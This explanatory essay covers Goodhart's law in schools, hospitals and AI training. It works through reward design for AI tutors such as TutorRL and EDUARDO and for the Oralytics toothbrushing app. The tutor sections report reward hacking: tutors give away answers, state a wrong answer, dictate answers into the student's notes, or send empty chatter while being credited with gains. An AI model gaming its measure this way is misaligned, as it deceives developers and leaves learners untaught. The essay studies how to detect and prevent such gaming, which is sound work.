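Goodhart's law describes what can happen to a measure that does pass such a check. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it while writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original version, that any observed statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

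Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. For example, some American police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. This made the statistics less accurate and let burglars off lightly, while the people who had committed the other crimes stayed free.

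A simple invented example shows how a proxy can collapse without any dishonesty. Suppose a tutor has ten hours with a student. Each hour spent on understanding adds 2 points to her test score and 2 units to her lasting knowledge. Each hour of coaching in how to spot the usual question types adds 3 points to her score and nothing to her knowledge. If the tutor spends *h* hours on understanding and the rest on coaching, then:

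- test score = 2*h* + 3(10 − *h*) = 30 − *h*
- lasting knowledge = 2*h*

A tutor trained to maximize test scores spends none of its ten hours with a student on understanding. The student gains 30 points and no knowledge. If the tutor had spent all ten hours on understanding, she would have gained 20 points and 20 units of knowledge. Judged by test scores alone, the tutor that taught her nothing looks 50% better.

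Suppose a researcher had checked the test earlier, when no tutor did any coaching and students differed only in how many hours of teaching they got. A student with three hours would have had 6 points and 6 units of knowledge, and one with eight hours would have had 16 of each. The test would have tracked knowledge perfectly, and the researcher would have recommended it as a target. But once tutors divide ten hours between teaching and coaching, each extra point comes with two fewer units of knowledge, even though the test is the same.

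Evidence that a test ranks students accurately does not show that a rise in their scores is real. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) argue in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* that traditional ways of validating tests are inadequate for judging gains when a lot depends on the results.

In this example, optimizing the score does no harm if teaching for understanding is the quickest way to raise it. If the questions were less predictable, so that an hour of coaching added only 1 point, the score-maximizing tutor would spend all ten hours on understanding. The developer could also add a second measure that coaching doesn't affect, such as asking the student to explain her method. If that measure captured lasting knowledge exactly and had a weight of *k*, an hour of understanding would earn 2 + 2*k* and an hour of coaching would still earn 3, so the tutor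 would choose understanding for any *k* above one half. No real measure is that exact. In practice, coaching also has diminishing returns, so a score-maximizing tutor would more likely mix the two activities than abandon teaching.

### When the best bonus is no bonus

Economists met the same problem when studying how employers should pay people. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills tested in the exam.

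In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks and earns a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to measured performance. Suppose one task can be measured and another can't, and the job is worthless to the employer if the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays only the fixed amount, even if the other task can be measured well.

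They assume that people will work up to a certain point without a bonus and, up to that point, don't mind how they divide their time. A teacher on a fixed wage will therefore follow an instruction to do some of each task. If there is any bonus for the measured task, however small, the teacher does better by moving all her attention to it, and the employer is left with nothing of value.

This result depends on the two tasks competing completely for the worker's attention. More generally, the best bonus rate rises and falls with

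*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

where *B*₁ is the value to the employer of slightly more of the measured task and *B*₂ is the value of slightly more of the unmeasured one. The fraction comes from the worker's costs of effort, and it gives the amount of the unmeasured task the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured one. If the tasks support each other, so that teaching fractions makes it easier to teach reasoning, the fraction is negative and the employer should pay a *larger* bonus than if the tasks were unrelated. The model is therefore an argument against rewarding scores only where raising them crowds out something valuable.

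Crowding out is a real possibility for an AI tutor, because a student will sit through only so many messages. The fixed wage is harder to apply to AI training, because a model learns nothing from training without a reward. The closest equivalents are to stop training early or to penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Both make the model optimize the measure less strongly, but they also give up some real improvement.

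Holmstrom and Milgrom propose two other remedies that suit AI systems better. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could likewise train a practice program on test scores and leave open-ended discussion to a teacher. An employer can also restrict what workers do instead of paying them more for doing the right thing. In the same way, a developer can forbid an AI tutor to reveal an answer before the student has tried the problem.

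### How people raised the numbers in schools

When governments rewarded schools and hospitals for outcomes, staff found four main ways to raise the measure without raising the underlying good. They neglected whatever the measure left out, falsified results, got rid of people who would bring the average down, or moved harm to where nobody measured it. An AI system can do some version of each without intending to, because training will reinforce any behaviour that raises the reward.

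Kentucky is the best-known case of narrowing. In the early 1990s the state held schools accountable for results on its own test, KIRIS. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that had no consequences for the schools. The testing researcher Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that "the gains in the state test were bogus." The two tests differed in content, so children might have learned some things that only KIRIS covered, but if their reading had improved dramatically, their NAEP scores would probably not have slipped.

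Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

In another Education Week (2008) piece, Koretz explained that scores can become inflated even when a test has no bad questions. This happens if teachers neglect important material that isn't on the test, or if the test's content and format are predictable enough to prepare for. Matching the test closely to the curriculum doesn't prevent this, and Kentucky's test was based on the state's standards.

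The size and cause of score inflation are less certain than its existence in Kentucky. A National Academies panel concluded that holding schools accountable had improved achievement by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation on outside tests, according to Education Week (2011). *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, disputes that high stakes cause inflation at all and calls the evidence "less than abundant". One study it criticizes did not identify the school district or the tests. The criticism is fair with regard to cause, but we still need to explain why the two sets of reading scores in Kentucky moved in opposite directions.

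Narrowing is probably the easiest kind of gaming for an AI tutor. Test questions drawn from a fixed bank or generated by another model may be even more predictable than a state exam. During training, the tutor can then learn to exploit patterns in the questions that a human teacher would never notice.

A cruder way to raise a measure is to falsify it. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the Chicago public schools for classes whose scores jumped unexpectedly and whose students gave suspiciously similar patterns of answers, a method designed to catch staff who altered students' test forms (NBER, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*). They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that even fairly minor changes in incentives affected how often it happened. Some states offered large rewards, such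 as California, where teachers could be eligible for as much as $25,000 in merit pay if their schools' scores rose a lot.

A tutor that only talks to students can't alter their test forms, but it can teach them the answers. This happened in an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, when schools paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors brought teaching machines and individualized lessons, and an outside evaluator discovered that they had been teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test, and their contract did reward that. The case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI tutors trained on scores, which also give individualized lessons and are rewarded for score gains.

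Developers can prevent most falsification by keeping the tutor away from the test questions and the marking. This should include the pretest, because a learning gain is the difference between two scores, and a tutor that gives a confusing pretest can produce a large gain without teaching anything. Similarly, a health app that relies on users to report whether they took their pills can raise the reported rate by making people embarrassed to admit they missed one.

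Organizations can improve an outcome measure by selecting people who are more likely to do well, which changes who is counted. The National Academies researchers were concerned that schools might push out weak students to improve their test scores or graduation rates. Education Week reported that a new federal rule might help by making schools count students as dropouts if they "transfer" to a school that doesn't award diplomas.

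Students who find an AI tutor unpleasant will leave, and this can distort its measured results. Suppose ten students use a tutor, and five gain 10 points each while the other five gain 2, for an average of 6. If three of the weaker students leave before the final test, the average among those who remain is 7.7, although nobody has learned any more. A developer who trains on completed tests would reward the tutor for driving those three away. Uneven dropout also probably exaggerated the harm from AI in Liu and colleagues' first fractions experiment, so it can mislead researchers even when nobody benefits from it. Counting every student who started removes most of the problem.

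### Hospital readmissions and the harm nobody counted

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program shows how hard it can be to tell whether harm has moved to outcomes that a measure doesn't cover. Since 2012 it has cut payments from Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* gives the maximum cut as 3% and notes that about half of all hospitals will face a penalty however much they improve, because the programme compares each hospital with the national average.

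A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for going home, but it can also lower the recorded figure without helping them. *Epidemiology of geographic disparities in heart failure among US older adults* lists several possible ways to do this, such as delaying a readmission until after day 30, keeping patients under observation without formally admitting them, or treating them in the emergency department. Hospitals can also record patients as sicker than before, which raises the expected number of readmissions used in the programme.

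Researchers disagree about whether patients died as a result. The same paper cites studies in which heart-failure patients had higher death rates at 30 days and at one year after the programme began. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* describes another study, based on 124,287 records of Medicare patients with heart failure, in which readmissions fell and deaths rose significantly during the penalty phase.

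But *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, which covers 2006 to 2014, found no evidence that the programme increased deaths. Deaths in the month after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia, but they were already rising for heart failure before the government announced the programme. The trend did not change for either condition, or for heart attacks, the third condition studied, when the programme was announced or took effect.

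The study of trends is more persuasive than a simple before-and-after comparison, because death rates were already rising before the programme began. But a steady national trend could still conceal harm at the hospitals under most pressure. And if hospitals gamed the readmission figure by recording patients as sicker than they were, death rates adjusted for sickness would also look better than they should, which could have hidden any harm from researchers.

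Researchers still can't agree, even though few outcomes are as clear or as well recorded as death. An AI system might shift harm to outcomes that its measure leaves out, and those harms will usually be vaguer. A tutor trained on mathematics scores could take up the evenings a student used to spend on history. A weight-loss app judged after twelve weeks could do best by promoting diets that people abandon soon afterwards. A developer can extend the follow-up and measure the side effects that seem most likely, but this works only for harms somebody has thought of. This is the hardest of the four kinds of gaming for a developer to prevent.

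Experience in schools and hospitals may overstate the problem for AI systems in one respect and understate it in another. Developers can read an AI tutor's conversations, change the reward and train it again, and governments can't do that with teachers. But most of Chicago's teachers apparently didn't cheat, though many must have had the opportunity. They knew what the test was for, and presumably many of them would have been ashamed to change a child's answers. A developer can try to train similar scruples into a model, but a reward based only on scores won't strengthen them and may weaken them.

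### Are gamed ratings easier to detect?

Defenders of outcome targets can reply that ratings are just as easy to game. Participants in research by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to models that flattered them, and a student may well give higher ratings to a tutor that does her homework. If both kinds of target can be gamed, it matters which kind of gaming a developer is more likely to notice.

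The flattery that ratings encourage is easier to detect than the narrow teaching that exam scores encourage. A developer can find flattery by reading transcripts of the conversations. If a tutor teaches only the question types that come up in the exam, the problem is much harder to see in transcripts, because each lesson looks good and the developer would have to notice what the tutor never teaches.

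But a developer can detect inflated scores by giving a different test. A student who has really learned to solve equations should do well on any reasonable test of them, including one the tutor was not trained on. Koretz detected the problem in Kentucky this way. Asking a user again how pleased she was doesn't provide an equivalent check on a thumbs-up, because a user who enjoys being flattered really is pleased. To show that the flattery did her no good, a developer has to measure what happened to her afterwards, which is an outcome. Gaming is therefore generally easier to detect in outcome measures than in user ratings, provided the developer has a second measure and it covers the harm.

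The second measure stays useful only while nobody optimizes for it. A developer who tries fifty versions of a tutor and keeps the one that does best on the outside test is also optimizing for that test, though more slowly than by training on it directly. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, recommends redesigning tests to reduce inflation, using several measures, setting attainable targets and giving professional judgment a role again. These remedies are not proven, and he adds that finding better alternatives will take experiment and rigorous evaluation.

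Setting a minimum score and then choosing among tutors by their ratings could still reward coaching, even though it seems like a modest, attainable target of this kind. Jacob and Levitt warn that incentives with sharp cut-offs are especially likely to distort behaviour. In the ten-hour example, suppose the minimum is 20 points. A tutor can reach it with six hours and forty minutes of coaching, then spend the remaining three hours and twenty minutes on whatever the student enjoys most. It would probably get better ratings than a tutor that spent all ten hours on understanding, so the developer would choose it even though the student had learned nothing. The minimum therefore has to be set on a test whose scores coaching does little to raise.

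## A worked case: tutors trained on measured learning gain

Two projects at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, show how much a developer can achieve by basing the reward on a better test. In the first, which produced a tutor called TutorRL, the student was tested on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor could earn the most reward by giving the answer away. Macina and colleagues then designed a test on which giving the answer away earns no extra reward, and used it to train a family of tutors called EDUARDO.

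In both projects, the student was a second language model, not a human pupil. Its "learning" meant solving more problems after the dialogue than before.

### One round of training

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, who included Macina, describe TutorRL in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They started with one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the tutor and used another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the student. They chose mathematics problems with a single numerical answer that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time unaided. A round of training has four steps:

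1. The tutor and the student discuss one problem for up to sixteen messages. Sometimes the student opens with an attempt, and sometimes the tutor speaks first.
2. The student writes out a full solution eight times, with the whole dialogue in front of it. The share of correct answers is its solve rate.
3. A third model, the judge, reads the dialogue and decides whether the tutor gave too much away and whether it was brief and natural. A formula combines this verdict with the solve rate to give the reward.
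4. The training procedure compares eight dialogues about the same problem. It makes the tutor's messages in the better-rewarded dialogues more likely and those in the worse-rewarded ones less likely.

The last step compares rewards because a reward of 0.5 means little by itself. If the tutor scores 0.9 in two of the eight dialogues and 0.5 in the other six, the average is 0.6, so training pushes it towards what it did in those two. Every message in a dialogue gets equal credit, including any that didn't help. But over thousands of dialogues, messages that only happened to accompany success should get little credit overall.

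TutorRL uses a simulated student because training requires thousands of dialogues. Each run covered about 2,000 problems with eight dialogues per problem, or roughly 16,000 dialogues, each followed by eight test attempts. A run took two days and cost about $400. Recruiting pupils for the same number of lessons would cost far more, and the early lessons would be bad.

### When telling pays

TutorRL's reward is

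*r* = solve rate + (verdict − 1) × *λ*

where the verdict is 1 if the judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is a penalty that the developers choose. An accepted dialogue earns its solve rate. A rejected one earns its solve rate minus *λ*.

Suppose that in one dialogue the tutor states the solution, the student then scores 0.9, and the judge rejects the dialogue. In another, the tutor guides the student, who scores 0.5, and the judge accepts. The reward is 0.9 − *λ* for telling and 0.5 for guiding, so guiding gets the higher reward only if *λ* exceeds 0.4. On a harder problem, where guidance gets the student only to 0.1, *λ* would have to exceed 0.8. Setting *λ* above 1 removes this dependence on the problem because every accepted dialogue then gets a higher reward than every rejected one, but this means that an accepted dialogue that teaches nothing is rewarded more than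 one that teaches a lot and gives away slightly too much.

The developers trained a tutor at each of several penalties and tested it on 500 new problems, with a different model as judge.

| Penalty *λ* | Rise in solve rate (points) | Dialogues with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
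| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training roughly tripled the rate of handover, even though the tutor's instructions still prohibited revealing the answer. With a penalty of 1.5, handover became rare and the student still improved almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor. Results for the penalties in between don't change smoothly. For example, a penalty of 0.75 produced less handover than 1.0 or 1.25, so the table is a poor guide to the exact penalty a developer should choose.

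Training can also cancel the penalty. If the tutor tells the student the answer in all eight dialogues about a problem, all eight lose *λ*, so the comparison still favours whichever dialogue told it most effectively. The developers tried removing this incentive by giving every rejected dialogue the same fixed reward. With a fixed penalty of 1, handover was 5.3%, but the solve rate rose by only 12.6 points.

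The student's solve rate falls 15 points between the first penalty in the table and the last. Some of those points were probably copying rather than learning, because the student took its test on the same problem with the tutor's solution in view. The solve rate doesn't separate the two, so the table doesn't show how much learning is lost in exchange for better tutor behavior.

A dialogue that the developers present as an example of good guidance shows a different weakness, because the tutor gives the student a wrong answer. In the problem, someone means to press a calculator's squaring key but presses the square-root key and gets 9. They must have entered 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor asked the student to work out 9², said that the correct answer "would have been 81", added that it was not giving the answer away, and asked for the answer. The student said 81 and the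 tutor congratulated it. In the paper's example of bad tutoring, another model works through the whole problem for the student and correctly gets 6,561.

The judge's instructions covered how much the tutor revealed and how it spoke, but not whether what it said was true. The solve rate should discourage false teaching, since a student who learns that the answer is 81 will fail the test, but it evidently hadn't eliminated the problem.

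### A test that doesn't reward telling

Macina and colleagues changed the test in two ways. First, the student faces a new problem that needs the same method, so remembering the original answer doesn't help. For example, after a dialogue about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, it might have to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write the new problems and kept each one only if the model got the same answer when it solved the problem again from scratch. They also discarded problems that the student found much easier or harder than the originals.

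Second, they hide the tutor's half of the conversation during the test, replacing each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)". The student can consult only what it wrote itself, so the tutor can raise the score only by getting the student to write down something useful.

The student makes sixteen attempts at the new problem after the dialogue. It has already made sixteen before any dialogue takes place, so the tutor cannot inflate the learning gain by spoiling the pretest. If the student improves, the gain is

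gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student who goes from solving 0.20 of attempts to solving 0.60 has improved by 0.40 out of a possible 0.80, so the gain is 0.5. Going from 0.60 to 0.80 also counts as 0.5, because in both cases the tutor has halved the student's failures. If the student gets worse, the gain is the raw change in solve rate, which is negative.

The reward adds two pass-or-fail conditions. A judge rejects the dialogue if the tutor gives away the solution, or if it says something false or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. A rejected dialogue receives a reward of −0.2 however well the student does afterwards. An accepted dialogue receives the student's measured learning gain as its reward, with a deduction if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

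Even if a fixed penalty already makes telling score worse than guiding, changing the test is useful because judges miss some cases. Suppose a tutor that tells gets past the judge with probability *q*, and that on the old kind of test telling produces a gain of 0.9 and guiding a gain of 0.5. Telling then earns 0.9*q* − 0.2(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 0.5 whenever *q* is above about 0.64. If the judge catches only one case in three, telling is still the better policy. If telling and guiding both produce a gain of 0.24 on the new test, telling earns less than guiding unless the judge misses it every time. A mediocre judge is then good enough, and the developers no longer have to balance the penalty against the gain.

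### Taking the repair apart

To find out what each change contributed, Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor again with one part missing each time.

| Version | Measured gain | Dialogues with handover | Preferred to a human teacher's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No pass-or-fail conditions | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Student tested on the original problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
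| Tutor's words left visible | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The last column comes from an automatic scorer of teaching quality, which compared the tutor's next message with a human teacher's at the same point in a dialogue. The 13% is unreliable because 27% of that version's messages reached the student blank, and a blank message can't reveal anything. These messages were blank because the tutor's reasoning had used up the space allowed.

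A developer who looked only at the measured gain would have concluded that none of the parts mattered. The tutor that gave the solution in 61% of dialogues produced nearly the same gain as the one that did so in 31%. Under the new test, giving the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, and training removes only behaviour that lowers the reward. Language models already tend strongly to answer questions before this training, so removing the incentive to answer was not enough.

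The version tested on the original problem still had both pass-or-fail conditions, but it gave away more solutions than the complete version. One would expect this if the judge misses some giveaways and testing on the original problem rewards them. The evidence is thin, because Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, at one size. They acknowledge that this can't establish that every part is necessary.

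The repaired test also needed fixes. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked it to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's own notes. Others sent empty pleasantries while the student solved the problem unaided, and were credited with the gain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though the researchers had designed the test with gaming in mind. They found the tricks by reading conversations and by having another judge estimate how much of the work the student had done. They now instruct the judge to reject a dialogue if the tutor dictates what the student should say or never engages with the problem.

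The largest tutor handed over solutions in 9% of dialogues both before and after training, but its measured gain rose from +0.22 to +0.29. Its teaching style changed much more. On replays of moments from real tutoring sessions, it gave better-judged support than leading commercial models given the same plain instructions, and came second to one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, in pressing students to reason rigorously. When the researchers added the benchmark's marking criteria to every model's instructions, the commercial models overtook it on rigour and on avoiding excessive help. Anyone who can describe good tutoring may therefore get much of it by asking a strong model. Training is more useful where nobody can write the instructions, or where the tutor has to be a small, cheap model.

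### How much help is too much

The handover figures in the two projects are not comparable. TutorRL's developers found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handed over the solution in 29.3% of dialogues, while Macina and colleagues got 93% for the same model. The two tests used somewhat different problems and instructions, and they also defined handover differently. The earlier judge mainly rejected tutors who gave the full answer at once or walked through the whole solution. The later one also rejects tutors who name the key method before the student has tried anything, even if they do so in a question. For example, asking "what do you get when you factor out x?" reveals that the student should factor out *x*.

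The rate at which a tutor hands over solutions is therefore also a proxy, and zero is not obviously the right target. In TutorRL's evaluation, Google's tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 handed over solutions in only 0.9% of dialogues, but the student's solve rate rose by just 4.3 points. The developers suspect that it withholds too much from students who need direct help.

Research on human learners supports a more flexible rule. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reviews studies in which people learned most when they got stuck, and a tutor's explanation worked best after that point. Confusion helped learners who resolved it but harmed those who became frustrated or bored. EDUARDO's instructions partly allow for this by letting the tutor demonstrate the idea on a different example if the student has really tried and can't produce any attempt. A judge can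 check from a transcript whether the tutor followed that rule, but it has to guess whether the student is productively confused or about to give up.

Real students will also object. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, found with simulated students that those who press for answers can often get them, including from TutorRL. (Whether a tutor is entitled to refuse an adult who asks for the answer is a moral question that neither reward addresses.)

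### A student that doesn't learn

The simulated student is a frozen model, so the dialogue doesn't change its weights. A good lesson improves its next answer only while the text of the lesson is in its context, and the measured gain is the size of that improvement. A test a week later would show no gain unless the researchers gave the model the text again.

This may explain why the new test didn't distinguish teaching from telling. The student gained about 0.24 whether it built the solution itself or copied it, presumably because a worked solution in its notes was equally useful either way. The difference can be large for people, as with the Turkish pupils whose AI tool gave them answers and who did well in practice but badly without it. Human students who had only been told the solution might well have scored worse on a new problem without access to the tutor's words. So the ablation shows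 that the test failed for this student, but it doesn't show that testing what people can do unaided fails in general.

There is also direct evidence that language models imitate pupils poorly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took nearly 2,000 real online conversations between middle-school pupils and mathematics tutors and asked models to write the pupil's next message. One version used TutorRL's student instructions almost unchanged, with the more capable GPT-4.1 playing the pupil. When the real pupil had made a mistake, this version made the same one about 2% of the time. Under various instructions, models tended to answer correctly too often and to write in tidy, punctuated sentences, while real pupils' messages averaged about four words.

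Matching a particular pupil's exact mistake is a demanding standard. Another real pupil would often fail it too, and models that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on real conversations matched only 5 to 8% of mistakes. But a tutor's skill lies largely in responding to mistakes, so it matters if the tutor practises on the wrong ones.

Macina and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. Their student isn't told to act confused, so its wrong answers are real failures, and the tutor has to find out what caused them. The mistakes are still a language model's, though, and a tutor that has practised on one model may have learned that model's peculiarities. To check for this, the researchers also evaluated the tutors with other students and judges, and the improvement mostly carried over. But those other students were also models, or appeared only in old transcripts where they couldn't react to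 what the tutor said.

Better simulators would probably help. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor trained against a simulator that had learned how students in general respond to advice. In a study with human raters, this tutor did better on all three measures than one trained against GPT-5.4 playing the student. The paper calls this a proof of concept, and ratings of a tutor's guidance don't show that students got better at chess.

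Such evidence is rare across the field. Of the 88 tutoring studies that *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* examined, 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested whether it lasted or carried over to different material. Many of the other studies weren't designed to show that anyone learned, so the survey doesn't count them as failures. But a developer who describes a tutor as "trained on learning gain" should specify whose learning was measured.

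Both projects also covered only mathematics, where a computer can mark an answer and another model can produce a similar problem by changing the numbers. It is much less clear what a similar problem would be for a student learning to write a history essay, or how the tutor's developers would mark sixteen attempts at it.

### Work the tutor stopped setting

EDUARDO's reward doesn't specify how to teach, apart from the two conditions and the limits on length, so changes in the tutor's habits indicate what the reward encourages. Macina and colleagues sorted the largest tutor's contributions into thirteen kinds before and after training. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the total and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%, as the conditions required. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests for the student to justify a step from 9.0% to 21.8%. The researchers hadn't told the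 tutor to ask for justifications, but a student that explains a step has the explanation in its own notes, which helps it on the test.

Another, less welcome change was that the trained tutor never set the student independent work. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help and leave students to try problems alone, so that they learn to manage without a teacher. The benefit comes over several problems, but EDUARDO's training dialogue covers only one and ends with a test.

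Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the student to work alone uses up messages and lowers today's gain from 0.30 to 0.25, but adds 0.05 to the gain on each of the next four problems. Over all five problems, the student gains 0.15 more. A reward based only on today's test includes the loss of 0.05 but not the later gains, so training removes the tutor's habit of leaving the student to work alone. Adding a penalty or a stricter judge would not restore the habit, because the reward would still contain no information about the other four problems.

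Encouragement was rare for a different reason. It made up 1.7% of the tutor's contributions before training and 2.0% afterwards. Encouraging a pupil may keep her working for another ten minutes, but the simulated student doesn't get discouraged and can't walk away, so encouragement doesn't affect its score. Training therefore didn't push the tutor to use more or less of it. Lengthening the dialogue to cover a whole term wouldn't change this unless the simulated student could also become discouraged.

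These two gaps call for different remedies. Independent work needs a reward with a longer horizon. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for choosing practice problems, with an algorithm that estimates what a pupil knows and plans several problems ahead within a module. This method doesn't train what the tutor says, and a longer horizon brings back the difficulty of working out which of many decisions deserves the credit.

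A developer could reward encouragement directly. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on eight qualities that a judge model scored from the finished dialogue, including emotional support and prompting students to reflect on their own thinking. In tests with a different model as judge, the score for prompting reflection rose from 37 to 83 out of 100. The score for emotional support rose only from 91 to 93 because it was already high before training.

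Chang and colleagues thereby reward qualities of teaching that a mathematics test would miss, but they replace the student's result with a judge's opinion of the teaching. A model can learn to sound supportive to a judge without helping a discouraged child, much as it can learn to sound helpful to a user. Combining the judge's scores with an unaided test would guard against some of this. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give encouragement relative to algebra scores, and the simulated student provides no basis for that choice.

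## Health apps: outcomes that depend on what the user chooses to do

A health app that aims at exercise, diet or medication adherence (how much of a prescribed treatment a patient takes) can improve these outcomes only by changing what the user does, whereas an insulin pump lowers blood sugar directly. A developer who trains the app to improve these outcomes is therefore training it to influence people. Unlike a simulated student, who sits through every lesson, a real user can ignore the app, and then it achieves nothing. A tutor also needs a willing student, but a good explanation can teach the student something before she has decided to do anything differently.

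Doctors, friends and alarm clocks also influence what people do, often to their benefit. Whether an app's influence is objectionable depends on how it works and on what the user wanted. Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, is a good example because its developers have published its full reward function.

### How Oralytics decides to send a prompt

Oralytics gives dental patients at risk of disease an electric toothbrush with sensors that record how long they brush and how long they press too hard. Twice a day, before each patient's usual brushing times, an algorithm decides whether to send a prompt to their phone. According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), some prompts tell patients they have won a gift, either for themselves or for their favourite charity. The other morning prompts are questions and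 answers, and the other evening prompts give feedback on earlier brushing. The system picks the type of prompt at random, so the algorithm controls only whether one is sent.

*Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt. The algorithm uses the time of day, how well the participant has brushed and how many prompts they have received over the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before. From these it estimates how much more reward it would get from sending a prompt than from sending nothing. Apart from a penalty for burdening the user, that difference is the prompt's effect on the person's brushing.

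The algorithm then turns its estimate into a probability of sending a prompt, always between 0.2 and 0.8. The randomness lets researchers compare similar moments with and without a prompt. Every Sunday the algorithm updates its estimates using everyone's results, because one person provides only 140 decisions in 70 days, which is too few to learn much from when brushing varies so much from day to day. If evening prompts work for some participants, the whole group becomes more likely to get them.

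### One decision in numbers

The reward for each decision is

*R* = *Q* − *C*

where *Q* is brushing quality and *C* is the cost of burdening the user. Quality is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180, so that the algorithm gains nothing from making people overbrush. The cost is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, the cost is

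*C* = 80 × [*B* > 111 and *A* > 0.5] + 40 × [*A* > 0.8]

where *B* is the participant's average quality over the past week, *A* is the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt, and each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. (Both averages give more weight to recent days.)

Suppose a woman averages 120 seconds and has had prompts at 60% of recent decisions. Tonight she would score 110 without a prompt and 125 with one. The algorithm's reward is 125 − 80 = 45 if it sends the prompt and 110 if it doesn't, so it does better by not sending it, even though the prompt would improve her brushing. No prompt could be worth sending tonight, because it would have to add more than 80 seconds, and the maximum score of 180 is only 70 above 110.

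A man who averages 30 seconds and has had just as many prompts incurs no penalty. If a prompt would raise his score from 30 to 45, it is worth sending. If he had already received prompts at 85% of recent decisions, the penalty would be 40 and the same prompt would not be worth sending.

The algorithm learns from these penalties rather than applying them as a rule. When it sends a prompt in such a case, it receives a smaller reward, and over several weeks it lowers its estimate of the reward from prompting in similar cases. Its simple linear formula can't represent a penalty that starts abruptly at 50% and applies only to good brushers, so it probably also lowers its estimates for some people the penalty wasn't meant for. Because the probability of sending a prompt never falls below 0.2, the woman would still get one on at least a fifth of such evenings.

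### What the trial found

Oralytics ran in a clinical trial from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 of them, because an engineering fault had spoiled the data for the other seven. To test whether the algorithm had really learned anything, they reran it 500 times in simulations where prompts had no effect in a particular situation, and checked whether its estimates from the real trial stood out from the simulated ones.

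The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening when people had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts were not worth sending in the morning to people who were already brushing fairly well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

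This doesn't tell us how much Oralytics improved people's brushing. Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of the trial's health results for separate publication. Their data do show room to improve how often people brushed. Participants scored zero at 48% of decision times, which usually meant they had not brushed. When they did brush, they averaged about 131 seconds, more than the two minutes dentists recommend.

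Many of the prompts also came too late. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 half-days in which a participant received a prompt and also brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant had brushed before the prompt arrived. Oralytics scheduled its prompts around the brushing times participants gave at the start, and it never updated those times.

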